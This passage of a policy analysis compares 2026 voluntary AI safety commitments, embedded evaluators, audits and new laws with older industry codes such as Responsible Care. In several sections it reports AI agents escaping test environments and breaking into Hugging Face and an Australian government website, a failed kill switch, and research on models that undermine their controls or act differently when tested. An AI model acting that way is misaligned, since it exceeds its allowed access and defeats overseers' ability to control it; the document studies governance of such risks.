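The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. This could bring the accord closer to an industry code run by an association. But neither Nvidia nor xAI belonged to the Forum at the end of 2024, and a body that coordinates companies cannot necessarily discipline them.

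### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic was the first to carry out its September pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

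Anthropic has given up the right to block METR from publishing its findings. The company can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the information. GNI's assessors, by contrast, need a company's permission before they put non-public material in a report.

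Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a harsh report could still put the partnership at risk.

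OpenAI's programme began on 16 November and is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to examine alignment (how far a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

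Apollo Research has described its terms in most detail. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Outside tests alone are a poor guide to this because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Apollo will see training data, records of the models' reasoning, and versions of the models from partway through training.

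| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Agreed questions, specific models and set periods |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it and can request only narrow removals | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

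OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits it worked under. Readers who know what an assessor couldn't examine are less likely to mistake a narrow finding for general approval.

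Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He found it plausible that OpenAI is meeting the accord, as it claims, but noted that the company did not mention the September promise. If he is right, OpenAI has kept the looser of its two promises and cited it in place of the stricter one.

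Access to staff matters because employees know where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, assessors learn less from employees who fear for their jobs.

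### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 nine companies and the leaders of nine countries signed a further declaration in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That wording leaves them plenty of room to decline. Both governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, outsiders could compare companies directly, as Overdevest's work on forest labels suggests they should.

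The developers also promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents were running inside a test. But the developers promise only to be able to stop, and the declaration sets no threshold at which they must. Nine months earlier, Anthropic, which signed the declaration, had given up part of its own promise to stop at a set threshold.

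Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the White House accord. Microsoft and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, also signed in Paris. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not, and neither did the governments of the United States and China.

### Where law has taken over

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. It describes companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design, but also as the arrangement that governs the most capable systems in practice. The second point is becoming less true because several governments now require some of what companies had promised.

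The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and, if necessary, ordering companies to withdraw them from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to protect models covers the area where Wang and colleagues found the least evidence that companies had kept their promises.

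The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association was no longer bound by Responsible Care.

In the United States, states have legislated before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Seoul promise to publish a framework therefore adds little for these companies. But the law does not specify which thresholds a framework must contain. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change, so the law does not prevent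 a change like Anthropic's.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers from 2028. The White House accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, about a year before that requirement begins. Once it does, the accord will go beyond the law only if its audits are stricter or cover more.

Two California bills deal with auditors, whom the accord leaves undefined. The 2025 draft of SB 813 provided for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers, and it offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The public could then at least see who the auditors are, which is not possible under the accord.

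Older laws may also give the voluntary promises some force. Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public commitment. A vague promise is hard to enforce this way because the Commission would have to show that the company misled people about something definite. The Commission is already investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies not to use safety as an argument for rules that keep out competitors.

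In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. The state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents, which none of the four assessors working inside the company can do.

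## How far the three histories apply to AI companies

The White House accord looks a lot like Responsible Care in its early years. Companies accept broad duties, most of them about procedures, and face no penalty for failing to meet them. But the chemical industry had more than a thousand firms, a public register of emissions and products that changed slowly, and the AI industry has none of these. The accord may therefore not lead to the same result, which was some gains where safety saved money and few where it didn't.

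### Few members and a weak association

A small industry should find it easier to police itself. Six companies can agree on a rule in one meeting, and each can watch the other five. Each also has more at stake in the industry's reputation than a small chemical firm did, so it has less reason to free ride. The nuclear operators' institute worked partly because it had few members.

Expelling a member also weakens a small association more than a large one. An association of 160 companies loses less than 1 per cent of its members when it expels one, while an association of six loses a sixth, and the company it expels may be the one that most needs watching.

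The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI companies have to a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 and were still the only members it listed in May 2024. Amazon and Meta had joined by the end of that year. The Forum identifies good practice, supports research and helps its members share information about risks, according to its *Our mission*. Members' fees pay for it, and only their representatives sit on its board, whereas campaign groups have votes in the FSC and seats on GNI's board.

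The Forum's membership criteria mainly screen companies at entry. As they stood in 2024, they require a company to prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. The company must also have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

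This screening protects the Forum against adverse selection better than Responsible Care's rules did in the 1990s. It does less about moral hazard. The criteria don't provide for checking on a company after it joins, penalizing it for weakening its guidelines or expelling it. The Forum's bylaws may provide for expulsion, but a member could loosen its rules considerably without breaching the published criteria. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it could still truthfully claim that its reviews might delay a release.

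Expulsion might not hurt much either. The Forum does not lobby, so a company that left would lose shared information and some respectability, but no political representation. If a rule forced a company to delay a valuable model, resigning would probably cost it less than complying, as it did for the solvent maker facing a stricter code.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

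According to a Chinese summary of that report by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the planned body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. Its membership rules were still undecided, and the planners did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

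The planned body is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, group it with bar associations as an organisation that regulates its members on the government's behalf. Most brokers cannot deal with the public unless they belong to FINRA, so leaving usually means giving up the business. But an AI company could leave the planned body and keep selling its models.

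The companies did not choose this weakness. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July for a body with government backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, by 李's account. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) also describes the new body as the companies' second choice.

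Antitrust law adds to the difficulty. Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could agree on safety standards, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Some people in the industry already fear that the new authority's standards will shut out open-model developers.

### The accord's auditor as a worked example

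An association can do little with its powers unless it can find out what its members do. The accord's external auditor is the first outside check that six leading companies have all promised to accept, so it is a good case for comparing AI auditing with auditing under the older codes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a rigorous audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Some of the paper's nearly 50 contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess Anthropic or OpenAI. These contributors have a stake in more auditing, but also more experience of it than almost anyone else.

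| | The accord's auditor | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, from any firm | The company, from accredited auditors, on standard terms that stop it shopping for a lenient one |
| Who pays? | The company | Payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the company, still to be developed |
| What does the auditor examine? | Whether the company's internal controls work | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harm across the whole company, including models it uses only internally |
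| What can the public read? | The accord requires nothing | A summary or redacted report giving the scope, conclusions and level of assurance |
| What follows a failure? | A report to a committee of the board, and no penalty | Possible loss of public contracts, if governments make audits a condition |

Suppose a company hires an accounting firm on 20 December 2026 to examine the controls that keep its AI agents off the internet during training. The auditors read the procedures, interview managers and check the logs of ten training runs that the company chose. In late January they tell the board's committee that the controls worked in all ten.

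The company has kept its promise, but if it carried out 400 runs that year, the auditors saw 2.5 per cent of them, and the company chose which ones. The auditors also had no common standard to apply, because the signatories' minimum standards were not yet due. If they had found two leaks, the accord would not have required the company to tell the public or delay a model.

The rule that the controls are meant to enforce may also have become looser. In September the companies promised to stop their models from entering technical systems in "unintended ways". The White House's December statement, as CNA quotes it, uses "unexpected ways". A break-in that a company foresaw but did not want would breach the first wording but arguably not the second. The change may be careless drafting, but an auditor would need to know which wording applies.

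### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and suggest level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

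Even a very good audit today cannot rule out serious deception by the company, because only a level 4 audit could do that, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. GNI's assessors had a similar problem with secret surveillance orders.

The accord does not specify a level. The accounting firm in the example would be at level 1 at best, while METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to level 2. Both arrangements would satisfy the accord, and outsiders who know only that each company has an auditor could not tell them apart.

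Studies of Responsible Care's audits suggest that access alone may not be enough, because those audits dealt with procedures. Most of the accord also concerns procedures. Auditors can more usefully check specific measures, such as whether old logging roads in certified forests have been closed.

AI companies have some practices of this kind. An auditor can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, or whether a shutdown mechanism works when triggered. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Testing the switch directly might have exposed the fault earlier.

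Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Like the engineering colleges that rechecked readings in Gujarat, it would check on auditors, though it might not repeat their tests. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also accredit auditors, but unless its board is independent, the audited companies would be deciding who may audit them.

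### Who could play the part of the timber buyers

Home Depot could influence logging companies because it bought a lot of timber and had a brand to protect. Its most obvious counterparts in AI are the businesses that pay for access to models. Clothing retailers have shown how far buyers can go. Clark and Hadfield recount that after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, American retailers such as Gap set common safety standards to write into their suppliers' contracts and had factories inspected. European retailers such as H&M went further and accepted binding arbitration, under a board that included trade unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization.

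The European agreement is a useful precedent because it gave a private code a real sanction without a new law. A group of banks could similarly refuse to renew contracts with any AI developer that failed to publish an audit within 60 days of a major release. But the balance of power is different, because a few large retailers bought from many factories and could switch between them, while in AI many customers buy from a few developers. A bank that has built its software around one company's model may find it expensive to leave.

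Cloud providers have more direct control, because they run many of the models and can see who is using them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. It rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but that none would be adequate against a capable state that ran a model itself.

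Google, Microsoft and Amazon run large cloud businesses and also develop AI, so they would be policing themselves or their rivals. Developers can also release a model's weights for anyone to download. People who run such a model on their own machines do not need a cloud provider, and some can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Insurers could ask for an audit before they cover a developer, much as a fire insurer might ask for sprinklers. But insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. If governments allow the exclusions, insurers that use them will not have to pay for AI damage, so they will have much less reason to ask for audits.

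Governments are also customers. Brundage and colleagues propose that public bodies require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter demands in areas such as health and defence. Ford and General Motors put similar pressure on chemical companies by requiring suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. A health ministry could write such a condition into its contracts without waiting for a general AI law. But the condition would be weak if the ministry accepted any auditor at any level of assurance.

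Investors may become another source of pressure. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. If claims like these succeed, investors will have a financial reason to ask how a company controls its agents. But Barnett and King's study of chemical shares suggests that investors can calm down before anyone knows whether conduct has improved.

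### Whether the 2026 break-ins worked as Bhopal did

Bhopal made chemical companies accept duties they had resisted for years. The 2026 break-ins also led AI companies to make promises. The American chemical association took almost four years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care, while six AI companies signed the accord less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. But Responsible Care was far more detailed than the one-page accord.

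Unlike Bhopal, the break-ins of 2026 caused no known deaths, so the alarm over them may fade faster, particularly in the United States, where President Trump has dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax".

But the break-ins may be a greater threat to the industry's shared reputation. One company's subsidiary ran the plant at Bhopal, so that company's competitors could claim that their own plants were different. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, so none of them can easily blame the problem on a rival's carelessness.

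The Bhopal disaster could not have been hidden, but outsiders usually learn about an AI agent's behaviour only if the developer or the victim notices it and discloses it. For example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website with Medicare statistics in June 2026, and the public heard about it in late September. A company that expects to be punished for admitting to an incident has a reason to look less hard for others. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia's review of the case recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines, along with protections for those who report.

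Australia's response to the incident differs most from how the chemical industry's codes developed after Bhopal. On 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for mandatory rules on frontier AI, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". It has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies covered. Still, the incident led Australia to plan binding rules within a few months, while in the United States it has so far led to a voluntary accord and several lawsuits.

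### Where the comparison is weakest

No government keeps a register for AI companies like the toxic-release register that let researchers test Responsible Care. A register of incidents would help, but the numbers would partly depend on how hard each company looked for them. Suppose one company monitors half of its agents' work and reports 100 incidents, while another monitors a tenth and reports 40. If the unmonitored work is similar, the first company had about 200 incidents and the second about 400, although the second reported fewer.

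There are also too few AI companies for the methods used to study the chemical industry. Even with more than a thousand plants in their sample, Li and colleagues could not measure the effect of certification on serious accidents. There are only about six frontier developers, and most have made similar promises, so researchers have almost no companies without such commitments to compare them with.

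AI products also change much faster than forests or chemical plants. An FSC certificate lasts five years, and a Responsible Care cycle lasts three. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. If a company released a new model every two months, a three-year cycle would cover 18 releases.

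They propose that every finding come with conditions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a fresh review, while software would monitor the parts that change daily. Auditors could examine a company's governance and safety culture less often, since these change more slowly. That gives management-system audits a more useful role than they had in Responsible Care, as long as other checks cover the models themselves.

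Competition may weaken voluntary rules more in AI than it did in the older industries. Clark and Hadfield argue that AI companies gain from building faster than their competitors and that making large systems safe is difficult and expensive, so the companies need regulation to slow down together. A chemical company that spent more on filters earned a little less, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival it cannot catch up with. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions into their frameworks for this reason.

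Zuckerberg disagrees, arguing that companies already have strong natural incentives to develop AI at a safe pace and that each should answer for its own products. The chemical industry's accident figures give this view some support, because a code without expulsions may have reduced accidents where safety saved companies money. Break-ins are embarrassing and expensive, so companies may well deal with them unprompted. The argument is weaker for risks that would fall mainly on other people, as toxic emissions did.

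Some AI harms may also be impossible to undo. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warn that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that models can spread quickly, allowing people to get around their safeguards. The FSC can require a company to restore a forest before readmitting it, but a company that has lost control of a model's weights cannot call back the copies.

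Industry codes have often deepened as companies learned from disasters. Responsible Care grew stricter after Bhopal, and GNI exists because of cases like Shi Tao's. Learning this way works only if the industry and the public can recover from the disaster. That may be too much to assume for the worst risks that Anderljung and colleagues have in mind, such as AI that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon.

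### Whether voluntary rules lead to binding ones

One side of the debate holds that companies and auditors should develop the practice first, so that lawmakers have something workable to adopt. Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield provide the best historical evidence for this view. They note that American securities regulation grew out of the private rules of stock exchanges, and that California requires garages that repair car air-conditioning to own equipment that meets a standard written by the Society of Automotive Engineers, a private body. They also suggest that voluntary industry efforts could come before government oversight of AI.

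The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the AI companies' first commitments were also meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. California's law on safety frameworks has since followed those commitments, just as similar duties in EU law followed some of GNI's procedures.

Not all supporters of this approach want it to lead to legislation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Zuckerberg said after the signing that the accord was "a start", but did not say what should come next.

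Others argue that only law can supply the sanctions. Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step but think it is unlikely to be enough unless an authority can identify and punish companies that break the rules, or governments license frontier models. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers.

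The older codes offer strong evidence for the view that voluntary codes need a regulator behind them. Responsible Care's pollution record supports it, as does the nuclear operators' reliance on a regulator that could shut a plant. Toffel and Short's results for companies with poor records also support it, and those are the companies a voluntary code most needs to change.

A voluntary code may also delay legislation. Clark and Hadfield concede that many self-regulation efforts aim to prevent government rules. GNI may have helped to defeat the bill that followed the Yahoo hearings, although most bills fail anyway. American AI companies turned to their own standards body after federal plans had stalled, so in their case the lack of a law led to the code. The code may now make a law seem less urgent.

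Law does not guarantee effective sanctions either. Clark and Hadfield discuss credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as failures of combined public and private oversight. To avoid both problems, they propose that governments decide what results AI companies must achieve and require each company to buy the services of a private regulator. These regulators would compete for customers under government supervision.

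Regulators could still compete for clients by being lenient, so the proposal depends on governments being willing to punish a regulator that lets its clients fail. A government without the expertise to judge AI companies might also struggle to judge their regulators, though it would only have to measure results, not write every rule.

The two sides overlap in both people and views. Hadfield contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* as well, and Anderljung contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most of these researchers expect government to eventually set the outcomes or approve the standards. They differ mainly in how much they trust voluntary practice to lead to that, and how long they would give it.

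Australia may provide an early test. Its proposed rules would require developers to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents. Some companies have already promised or begun to do all of these. If the law passes, the first side could claim that companies developed these practices before parliament adopted them. The second could answer that the government acted only after an agent had broken into one of its websites and after it had decided that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate.
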